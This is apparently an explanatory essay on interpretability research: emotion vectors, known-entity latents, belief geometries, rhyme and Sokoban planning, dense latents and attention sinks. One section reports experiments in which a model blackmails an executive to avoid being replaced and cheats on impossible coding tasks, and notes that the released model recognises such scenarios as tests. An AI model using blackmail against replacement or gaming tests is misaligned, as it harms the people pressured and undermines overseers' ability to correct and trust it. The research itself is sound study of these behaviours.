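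The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}$$

Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes what the stories share, such as being stories. Finally, they removed from each vector the directions along which activations vary most in unemotional dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

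A vector made this way could still reflect vocabulary that frightened characters tend to use. To check, the researchers varied only the number in the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". They measured the vectors' activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of the "calm" vector fell as the dose became dangerous. The sentence contains no frightening words, so the activation must depend on what the model infers about the dose.

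### Which activities does the model prefer?

Sofroniew and colleagues next asked whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They listed 64 activities and had the model choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons. From these choices they calculated an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

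They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the vectors on the words that name the activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activation along the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, they added a vector at the words for half of the activities, left the other half alone, and ran the choices again. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of $\Delta$ points should win a share

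$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of its comparisons. An activity that used to tie with its rival would therefore win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. The researchers tried 35 vectors in this way. The better a vector had predicted the model's preferences, the more it changed them when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

This is the study's best evidence for a stance towards a particular content, because adding a vector to the words for an activity changed how much the model preferred that activity. But the vector may instead have changed what the words represented. With "blissful" added, "format data into tables" might represent an unusually delightful kind of formatting, which the model would prefer for the same reason it prefers anything described as delightful. The steering was also strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical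 residual stream vector, whereas the study's experiments on misbehaviour used a tenth of that length or less.

### The concept of fear and a state that works like fear

A horror writer can use the concept of fear while feeling calm, and a rabbit can be afraid without having the concept. A state works like fear if apparent threats cause it and it leads to behaviour typical of fear, whether or not fear is the topic. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.

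The experiments on misbehaviour provide evidence about the second half of the definition, though mostly for desperation. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it. Without steering, it blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs of one scenario. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering in the opposite directions lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version identifies such scenarios as tests so often that it does not blackmail anyone.

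In another test, the model had to write code for tasks that no honest solution can complete. Going from suppressing "desperate" to raising it increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change to "calm" reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects, because raising either "sad" or "happy" made blackmail less common.

When the researchers raised the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, whereas raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Sonnet talk about the bridge. So the "desperate" vector does more than put a topic into the text. The effect of negation also suggests that the emotion vectors represent more than a topic. A feature for the concept of fear should be active on both "I'm afraid" and "I'm not afraid", because both are about fear. The emotion vectors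 were active on both kinds of sentence in the early layers, but by the late layers they had dropped almost to zero on the negated ones.

However, the researchers made these vectors from stories about invented people, and the vectors are active when the model reads about anyone's emotions. Both sets of facts fit the explanation that a vector represents *someone* as afraid or desperate, and the model uses this to predict what that person will say or do next. The prediction is a line of dialogue if the person is a character in a novel, but it is the model's own behaviour if the person is the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that these imply nothing about subjective experience.

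If this is right, the concept of fear and the state that works like fear don't need separate features, because one representation can serve as both, depending on whom the model applies it to. To test how separable the two are, a researcher could strengthen the "afraid" vector only while the model reads a letter from a frightened stranger, then give the model an unrelated task that involves some risk. If the model took fewer risks, the vector would have affected more than its representation of the stranger.

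### Whose emotion is it?

An emotion vector could track the feelings of the user, the assistant character, somebody in a story, or conceivably the network itself. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their values at the colon before the reply. The values at the colon predicted those during the reply better (0.87) than the values from the user's message did (0.59).

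The vectors also switch from one person's emotions to another's within a passage. When a text says that one friend is calm and another is upset, and later refers to one of them as "her", the vector for that friend's emotion becomes active again in the later layers. Anthropic adds that the vectors follow the character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's own reactions when the story ends. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active first on a panicked email from the executive and later on the model's reasoning about its own replacement.

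To look for a representation used only for the assistant, the researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant have different emotions. They made four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The two sets for the current speaker's emotion were very similar, whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The two sets for the other speaker's emotion also resembled each other, but were nearly perpendicular to the first two. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

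The vectors therefore work rather like the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. Someone monitoring the "desperate" vector can't tell whether the assistant is in a desperate state without checking whose turn it is, and even that check isn't fully reliable. In another version of the dose experiment, a user who has taken a dangerous amount writes that they feel great. The "terrified" vector was more active on the user's words when the dose was dangerous than when it was safe, although nobody had expressed terror. Here the vector seems to follow how alarming the situation is.

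Human emotions usually last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers tried to find a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hide their emotion or talk about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that such classifiers miss. The model might also not need one, since attention lets it look up earlier tokens whenever a character's mood becomes relevant.

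None of this gives a reason to ascribe the emotions to the network itself rather than to the characters it writes. But the assistant character has a typical emotional profile. After the model was trained as an assistant, it had higher values for "brooding" and "gloomy" just before its replies than it had before training, and lower values for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shift was similar for neutral and distressing prompts.

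The vectors are incomplete as entries in Chalmers's log. Fear usually has an object, such as harm to the user or being replaced, but the "afraid" vector is the same in both cases. Like a truth direction, it depends on the surrounding activations for its content. The preference experiment suggests that position can supply this content, but nobody has yet shown that a vector is bound to a particular proposition in the way that "Greg" is bound to "Italy".

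### Known and unknown names

If a feature marks uncertainty, it should reflect what the *model* doesn't know, whatever the text is about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every latent in public sparse autoencoders, they calculated

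$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names of each sort on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on 90% of the unknown players and 15% of the known ones scores 0.75 for players. They picked the latent whose *lowest* score across the four types was highest, and did the same in reverse for known names.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" latent was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both latents were active across basketball and film, so neither could be responding to the topic.

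Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model. With the "unknown" latent raised, the model refused to answer almost every question, even one about a famous player. Removing that latent's direction from the model's weights made refusals much less common. With the "known" latent raised, the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. Raising "unknown" also weakened later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it, and made the model less likely to answer yes when asked whether it was sure it knew a name.

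Jack Lindsey and colleagues described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. As summarised in *Seven Mental*, the model declines to answer by default, and a "known entity" feature suppresses the refusal. When this feature activates by mistake, the model can make things up.

These latents come close to being a stance, though towards a name rather than a proposition. They affect the model's answers and its description of its own knowledge in the way ignorance or familiarity should, and they can be wrong. But a model can recognise Michael Jordan and still be unsure when he was born, and the latent doesn't distinguish the facts about him that the model is sure of from those it isn't.

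For that reason, a second result looks more promising at first. In an older Gemma chat model, the researchers found a latent whose activity just before an answer helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. It ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one about 73% of the time. But the ordinary texts that activate it most are news reports stating that the cause of a fire is under investigation or that a patient's condition hasn't been disclosed, and the model needn't be unsure of anything while it reads these. The latent is probably a concept of things being unknown, which is something the model represents rather than a state of uncertainty. Predicting errors isn't enough to show that a latent is such a state, because even one that only evened out the odds of the possible next words might look like doubt.

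### Degrees of belief

A credence needs more than an on-off mark, because it says how likely something is. There is a natural way for a network to store one. Suppose that a text comes from one of three hidden sources and the model has to work out which. It could give each source a vector and store the mixture

$$\mathbf{h} = p_1\mathbf{v}_1 + p_2\mathbf{v}_2 + p_3\mathbf{v}_3, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1$$

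where the $p$s are its probabilities. All such mixtures lie in a triangle whose corners are the three vectors. A model that is sure of the first source is at the first corner, and one with no idea is in the middle. With more sources, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in more dimensions. Earlier researchers found shapes like this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could calculate the right probabilities and compare.

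Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such geometries in Gemma 2 9B. He grouped the 16,384 latents of one autoencoder by the similarity of their directions and fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the residual stream. Thirteen groups looked like triangles or tetrahedra. He also put random groups of latents through the same screening, and three passed.

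A group can look like a triangle even if each latent covers only its own corner and the mixtures mean nothing. So Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent does. He tested points near the corners and points in the interior separately. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one test, and none of the three random groups did.

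Levinson treats this contrast as his central result, but three random groups are very few. If being random made no difference, and five of the 16 groups passed, the chance that all five would be among the 13 is

$$\binom{13}{5}\Big/\binom{16}{5} = \frac{1287}{4368} \approx 0.29$$

The comparison also favours the shapes, because a position combines information from several latents. Comparing a position with a few latents together would be fairer.

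Only one of the five groups also did well in steering. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the model towards a corner, the continuation matched that corner 42% of the time, as judged by a second language model, compared with 15–36% for the random groups. But this group passed the prediction test only near its corners. Position in the interior, where a graded belief should matter most, predicted nothing. Levinson says his results don't confirm that the model tracks probabilities.

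If someone confirmed such a shape, it would meet the test for an attitude better than an emotion vector does. Its corners would represent the contents, and the distance from each corner would represent the degree of belief in that content. The degree of belief would belong to the group of latents rather than to any single one, so a list of labelled latents would leave it out.

### Planned rhymes

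To write a rhyming couplet, the writer has to steer the second line towards a word that rhymes. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Activity for "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model often ended with "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed too, from a comparison with a starving animal to a remark about a powerful habit. The researchers could also insert "green", and the line then ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

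These few examples all come from one closed model, so Maar and colleagues tried something similar on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation for first lines with one rhyme from the mean for first lines with another, and added the resulting direction at a single token at the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had ended with the original one.

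To check that steering had changed the rest of the line too, they deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the middle of the steered line must have been leading up to the new rhyme. They also tried questions with one-word answers. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

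Some of these results could occur without any plan at the steered position. In most of the models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activation there may change how the model represents that word's sound, and later layers would then produce a rhyme for a different word. Steering at the line break, which has no sound of its own, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The results for these two models and for Haiku are better evidence of a plan.

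On Ward's account, a goal should help a system reach the same outcome in different ways. Inserting "green" fits this fairly well, since the model has to find a new line that leads to that word. But the content of the plan is just a word or a sound, and nothing in the "rabbit" activity marks it as intended rather than mentioned or remembered. It counts as a plan because it is active before the word is due and because the model uses it to reach that word when producing later tokens. The stance lies in how the model uses the feature, which the label "rabbit" alone doesn't show.

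### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned to play on an 8 × 8 board by trial and error. Its designers gave it no planning procedure or explicit model of the game.

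The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually trace a route from each box to a target.

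These routes change as the network computes. Some grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the readings predicted what it did afterwards more accurately.

They then edited the plans. In 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, they added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. They did the same with 200 puzzles about routes for a box. As a comparison, they used random vectors of similar length:

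| Layer | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much more reliably than random vectors, especially in the last layer. But results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so disturbing the network can sometimes be enough to move it off the short route.

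Each reading is a proposition about the future, such as "a box will leave this square to the left". It could be the network's forecast of its own behaviour or an instruction that it follows. The edits suggest that it is an instruction, because the player's moves changed to match the edited reading. In Millikan's terms, the reading is like a grocery list used for shopping. The directions found in the Othello network also stand for propositions about squares, but they describe the board as it is. Whether a set of directions is a plan or a description depends on how the network uses it, and a label such as "box, this square, left" doesn't show that.

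Bush and colleagues' probes decode the route by which a box will reach a target, but none of them decodes the goal of getting it there. The network may have no feature for that goal. Because the goal is the same in every Sokoban puzzle, training could have built it into the weights, where it would shape every plan without being represented in the activations.

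## Which features do useful work without representing anything?

A network may have a goal that no feature represents, and it may also have features that do something it needs without representing anything. The heart shows how this is possible, since its contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that they tell the blood to do so. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, borrows this example from the philosopher Carolyn Price to illustrate a state with a function but no content.

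Language models need internal bookkeeping, such as controlling how confident their predictions are and switching off parts that have nothing to contribute. Removing a feature that did one of these jobs would make the model worse, but the feature could not be right or wrong about anything. Chalmers allows for such features when he says that some may be useful to the network but hard to interpret. Automated labels won't reveal them, because a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always give a description, even if the feature represents nothing.

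Features that are active on a large share of all tokens are good candidates for doing useful work without representing anything, since they can't stand for something mentioned as rarely as a bridge.

### Dense latents

Sparsity training is supposed to make each latent active on few tokens, but many sparse autoencoders have some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10%. Some suspected that dense latents resulted from a fault in the training method and added penalties to get rid of them.

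In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They set the activations to zero within the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training method creates dense latents, the new autoencoder should have developed a fresh set, but it developed almost none. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

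So something in the model's activations gives rise to dense latents. The experiment doesn't show what that part of the activations does, or that each dense latent matches a unit the model itself uses. Dense latents are active together so often that a different set of directions in the same subspace could reconstruct the activations about as well.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's output can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents for a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is 2, the latents output 2 and 0, and if it is −2, they output 0 and 2. One of the two is then active on nearly every token. To measure this pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ the score

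$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a latent's encoder weights and $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two dense latents with separate labels may therefore be the two ends of one scale.

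The researchers sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, with a test for each:

| Class | Test for belonging to it |
|---|---|
| Position | The value along the latent's direction rises or falls with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence (rank correlation stronger than 0.4) |
| Context-binding | When steering changes the topic of the model's text, it changes to the intended topic more than 75% of the time |
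| Nullspace | More than 20% of the length of the encoder weights lies along directions that barely affect the next-token scores |
| Alphabet | Of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most, or the 100 it suppresses most, at least 90 start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (score above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5) |
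| Principal component | The latent's direction has a cosine above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most |

Latents that track sentences, paragraphs or meaningful words are mostly in the early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle, and alphabet and nullspace latents become common near the output. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of all dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

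### Nullspace latents and the model's confidence

A model computes its next-token scores by multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. Some directions in the residual stream affect these scores a great deal and others hardly at all. The researchers used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to rank the directions by their effect, and took the ten weakest. If these are the columns of $U$, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a latent's encoder weights, then

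$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert U^\top\mathbf{w}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

is the share of the length of $\mathbf{w}$ that lies in this near-nullspace. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction would have an $\alpha$ of about $\sqrt{10/2304}\approx 0.07$. In the last layer, 99.6% of latents were below 0.2. Three-quarters of the remaining few were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

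Activity that barely affects the scores directly can still affect them through normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by its length and multiplies it by a constant. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in the nullspace has length 4. The two parts are perpendicular, so the whole vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 shrinks the first part to length 0.6. Without the nullspace part, the first part would have length 1 after the division, and every difference between two tokens' scores would be 5/3 as large.

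If only two tokens were possible and their scores differed by 1.2, the difference would grow to 2, and the probability of the more likely token would rise from 77% to 88%. The ranking of the tokens would stay the same, but the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, would fall from 0.78 to 0.53 bits. Nullspace activity can therefore make every prediction more or less confident.

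Sun and colleagues tested whether the latents do this by replacing the activation's value along each latent's direction with a fixed baseline and measuring the change in output entropy. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 random latents did. The largest effect came from one member of a pair whose combined activity also correlates strongly with entropy, and removing that latent made the model more confident. When the researchers repeated the ablation with the normalisation factor held at its original value, the entropy changed much less, as it should if the latent works mainly by changing the length of the vector.

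Researchers had already found single neurons that work this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 that write mostly to the nullspace and change the entropy but barely affect the ranking of tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without normalisation, where these neurons lose their effect.

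Some nullspace latents don't fit this account. Removing them has almost no effect on entropy, so what they do is still unknown.

### Latents that change with the topic

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for long stretches of text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents bind to whichever ideas matter in the current text, much as the word "it" refers to different things in different conversations.

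They tested this by having Gemma continue texts of at least 400 tokens, either normally or while steered towards one latent of a pair. Another language model acted as judge, comparing each continuation with earlier passages in the same text that had activated each latent. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation to the intended topic. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict were in the intended direction.

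They then gave the judge passages from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 best pairs, the judge called 2–5% of continuations unclear when given passages from the same text, but 53–80% when given passages from other texts. Knowing what a latent meant in one text was therefore little help in predicting what steering with it would do in another.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because any continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other parts of that text more than it resembles passages from unrelated texts. An ordinary concept latent would make a good control, since examples from other texts should work nearly as well for it. The successful steering is better evidence, because the judge chose between two topics from the same text. Each latent could still have one constant but very abstract meaning that neither people nor the judge recognised.

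### Value-like and pointer-like features

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, published in July 2026, uses the programming terms "value" and "pointer" to make a similar distinction. A value-like feature, such as one for Paris, is tied to the same information wherever it is active. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the context supplies.

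The researchers looked for both kinds in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five tasks:

- **Copying.** A sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word labels.** The prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find the trigger words among distractors and give their label.
- **Invented rules.** The prompt includes rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one for a new character.
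- **Translation.** After a few examples, the model translates a new word. This mixes an operation that the prompt specifies with knowledge from training.
- **Facts.** The model names the country that a city is in.

For each of the first four tasks, they kept the latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. For the facts, they searched for latents that could switch the model's answer, for example from France to Japan, without changing other information about the city. They did this with three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 latents. The table gives the results for the top-k type. The model answered all the examples correctly before any ablation.

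| Task | Latents found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Facts | 2,828 | not tested | not tested |

The model relies on these small sets of latents, but how much removing them lowers accuracy depends on the autoencoder. With a standard ReLU autoencoder, removing the five copying latents lowered accuracy only to 95.7%.

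The researchers then removed one latent at a time and recorded how the token scores changed. If $z$ lists the strengths of all the latents, $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, and $e_j$ picks out that latent, the effect of removing it is

$$\Delta_j = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model and returns the token scores. Both terms use the autoencoder's reconstruction, so its errors don't count as part of the latent's effect. Removing a latent always changes the reconstruction along the same direction, but later layers can make the effect on the scores differ between prompts.

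The researchers found 239 pointer-like latents across the four tasks and three autoencoders, counting a latent once for each task it was found in. Only three changed the scores in one consistent direction. Three more had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the other 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for. One would expect this from a feature that helps with copying, because it has to raise the score of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and the score of "car" when the word is "car", so the score that falls when it is removed depends on the word.

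However, scattered effects are poor evidence that a feature has no content. A feature can stand for France everywhere and still make different next words more likely in different sentences. Among the value-like latents active in enough prompts to analyse, 14–36% had effects with some simple structure, depending on the autoencoder. But only 25 of 10,632 changed the scores in a single direction, an even smaller share than among the pointer-like latents.

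### Attention sinks and massive activations

A feature that does the same thing whatever the text is about would be a better candidate for having no content. Attention provides one. At each token, an attention head spreads its weight over that token and the earlier ones, and the weights must add up to 1. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current word must still put its weight somewhere when there are none. Trained models tend to put spare weight on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The same token usually has massive activations, meaning that a few entries of its residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal.

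Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations and attention sinks through several open models. One or two early blocks write the huge values, and blocks near the end cancel them by adding their opposites. In between, normalisation makes the rest of the vector negligible by comparison, so later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the token was. When the researchers put each vocabulary token at the start of a text, more than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations in all seven models. The vector therefore carries almost no information about the text, and the researchers compare it to a fixed model parameter. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

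To find out what these features are for, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with various changes. In the table, lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
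| A gate for each head, controlled by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

When each head has its own off switch, sinks nearly disappear and the model predicts text just as well, which suggests that the sink was serving as the off switch. Extra normalisation shrinks the massive activations but leaves the sinks, so the model can make sinks in other ways. These models were all trained with the changes in place. A model that has already learned to use massive activations depends heavily on them. The researchers cite earlier work in which disturbing the weights tied to these activations made performance collapse.

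*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations also help keep training stable. On this account, attention sinks concentrate gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during training, on a few tokens, and massive activations weaken these gradients. If this is right, massive activations exist partly for reasons unrelated to processing any particular text.

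### Ramsey's challenge

We can always suggest a content for such features. A massive activation could mean "this is the first token", and an entropy latent could mean "I am unsure". In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system, which he calls the job description challenge. If we can explain everything the state does by treating it as a switch or a relay, its supposed content adds nothing to the explanation and we should drop it.

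Ramsey began to worry about this as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, when he asked researchers how the units in their neural networks functioned as representations. They often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" Attention sinks and volume controls may be examples of features that do something else.

In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey is particularly critical of counting "receptors" as representations. These are states that reliably respond to something and then cause something else. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we don't say that it represents them. Ramsey does count the parts of an internal model as representations, because a system can use the model in place of the thing itself to work out what will happen. Sprevak, reviewing the book, takes it to argue that mental representations add nothing to most psychological explanations.

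Many people think this standard is too strict. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists needn't exclude mere detectors, because nobody yet knows which properties will help to explain cognition. Chalmers counts even a thermostat as representing the temperature, although its sensor is a typical receptor. Facchin (2021) instead argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that some receptors have all the features that are supposed to set internal models apart, so the models don't meet the standard either.

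If Facchin is right, hardly any feature represents anything, and even the Golden Gate Bridge feature does not. We can still use the challenge to compare features by asking what each one's supposed content would help us predict that a description of the mechanism would not.

### Features that work like switches

By this standard, massive activations are the clearest case of useful features without content. The content "this is the first token" doesn't fit, because full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations too. A massive activation at a full stop in the middle of a text gives attention heads another place to put spare attention weight, and isn't a misclassification of that token as the first one.

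The entropy latent is harder to judge, because the description "the model is unsure" would predict well when it is active. But a latent can track uncertainty without representing it, just as the setting of a volume knob tracks loudness without representing it. The entropy latent is in the last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding, so no later layer can use it to make the model hedge or check its answer. By contrast, the "unknown name" latent that Ferrando and colleagues found makes Gemma refuse questions and makes it less likely to say it knows a name.

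When the model is confidently wrong, we can fully describe the entropy latent's failure as a badly set control, although someone who thinks the latent represents uncertainty could say that it misrepresents it. Something earlier in the model has to determine the setting, and that could well represent uncertainty, so it is the better place to monitor how uncertain the model is.

Alphabet latents are also probably just switches. One in the last layer is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with "r". Saying that it represents the claim that the next word starts with "r" adds nothing to saying that it changes the scores of those tokens. Ward uses "trigger" for a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. For example, a motor neuron that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, but it doesn't represent the command to contract.

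Principal-component latents may do nothing useful for the model. An autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by learning the direction along which activations vary most, and nobody has shown what the model uses these latents for.

### Features that may have content after all

Position latents do seem to represent position. Their values rise or fall as a text goes on, so points along a latent's direction correspond roughly to points in the text. They can also do more than detect punctuation. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues added line breaks inside a paragraph, a paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to them.

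We lack evidence that the model uses its position latents. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop, but they haven't tested this by changing a position latent. One could push such a latent towards "late in the sentence" while the model writes. If the model then ended its sentence grammatically but sooner than usual, a misrepresented position would explain this better than a simple trigger for full stops would. If the change only made a full stop more likely, even in the middle of a phrase, the latent would be a trigger like the alphabet latents.

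Meaningful-word latents carry information about whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (many score about 0.8), but nobody has shown that later layers use it. They are receptors in Ramsey's sense, so he would not count them as representations, but anyone who counts the thermostat as one should count them too.

If context-binding latents work as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest, there is a stronger case than for most features that they represent something. Steering with the same latent leads to output about casinos in one text and healthcare in another, and we can predict which only if we know what the latent currently stands for. Its content would then change from text to text, so no permanent label could be right. If each latent instead has a constant abstract meaning, it still represents something unfamiliar.

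Pointer-like features don't describe anything, but they might represent an instruction, such as "copy the word that came next". Ward tests for this by asking whether a state can reach one outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's brain can lead the monkey to grasp different objects with different finger movements. A copying feature is similarly flexible, because it leads to "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

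Ward also requires that the state make a specific contribution to the outcome. Throwing a ball depends on brain states that maintain balance, but those states don't represent throwing, because nearly every other action depends on them too. The copying latents may not represent copying either, because they may support many tasks that rely on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports an overlap between tasks which implies that four of the five copying latents in the table were also among the nine for word labels.

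Researchers could test this by switching on the copying latents while the model translates a list of words. If the model repeated the English words instead of translating them, the latents would be specific enough to count as an instruction to copy. If it just translated worse, they would be more like balance.

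## Can a feature stand for something people have no word for?

Massive activations seem to be hard to label because they represent nothing, but another feature might be hard to label because people have no concept of what it represents. It might also represent something familiar that the labeller missed.

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from a distance, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. So researchers can study a feature without naming it, by checking whether people or other networks can learn from examples what it responds to.

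### Patterns in images that people can't see

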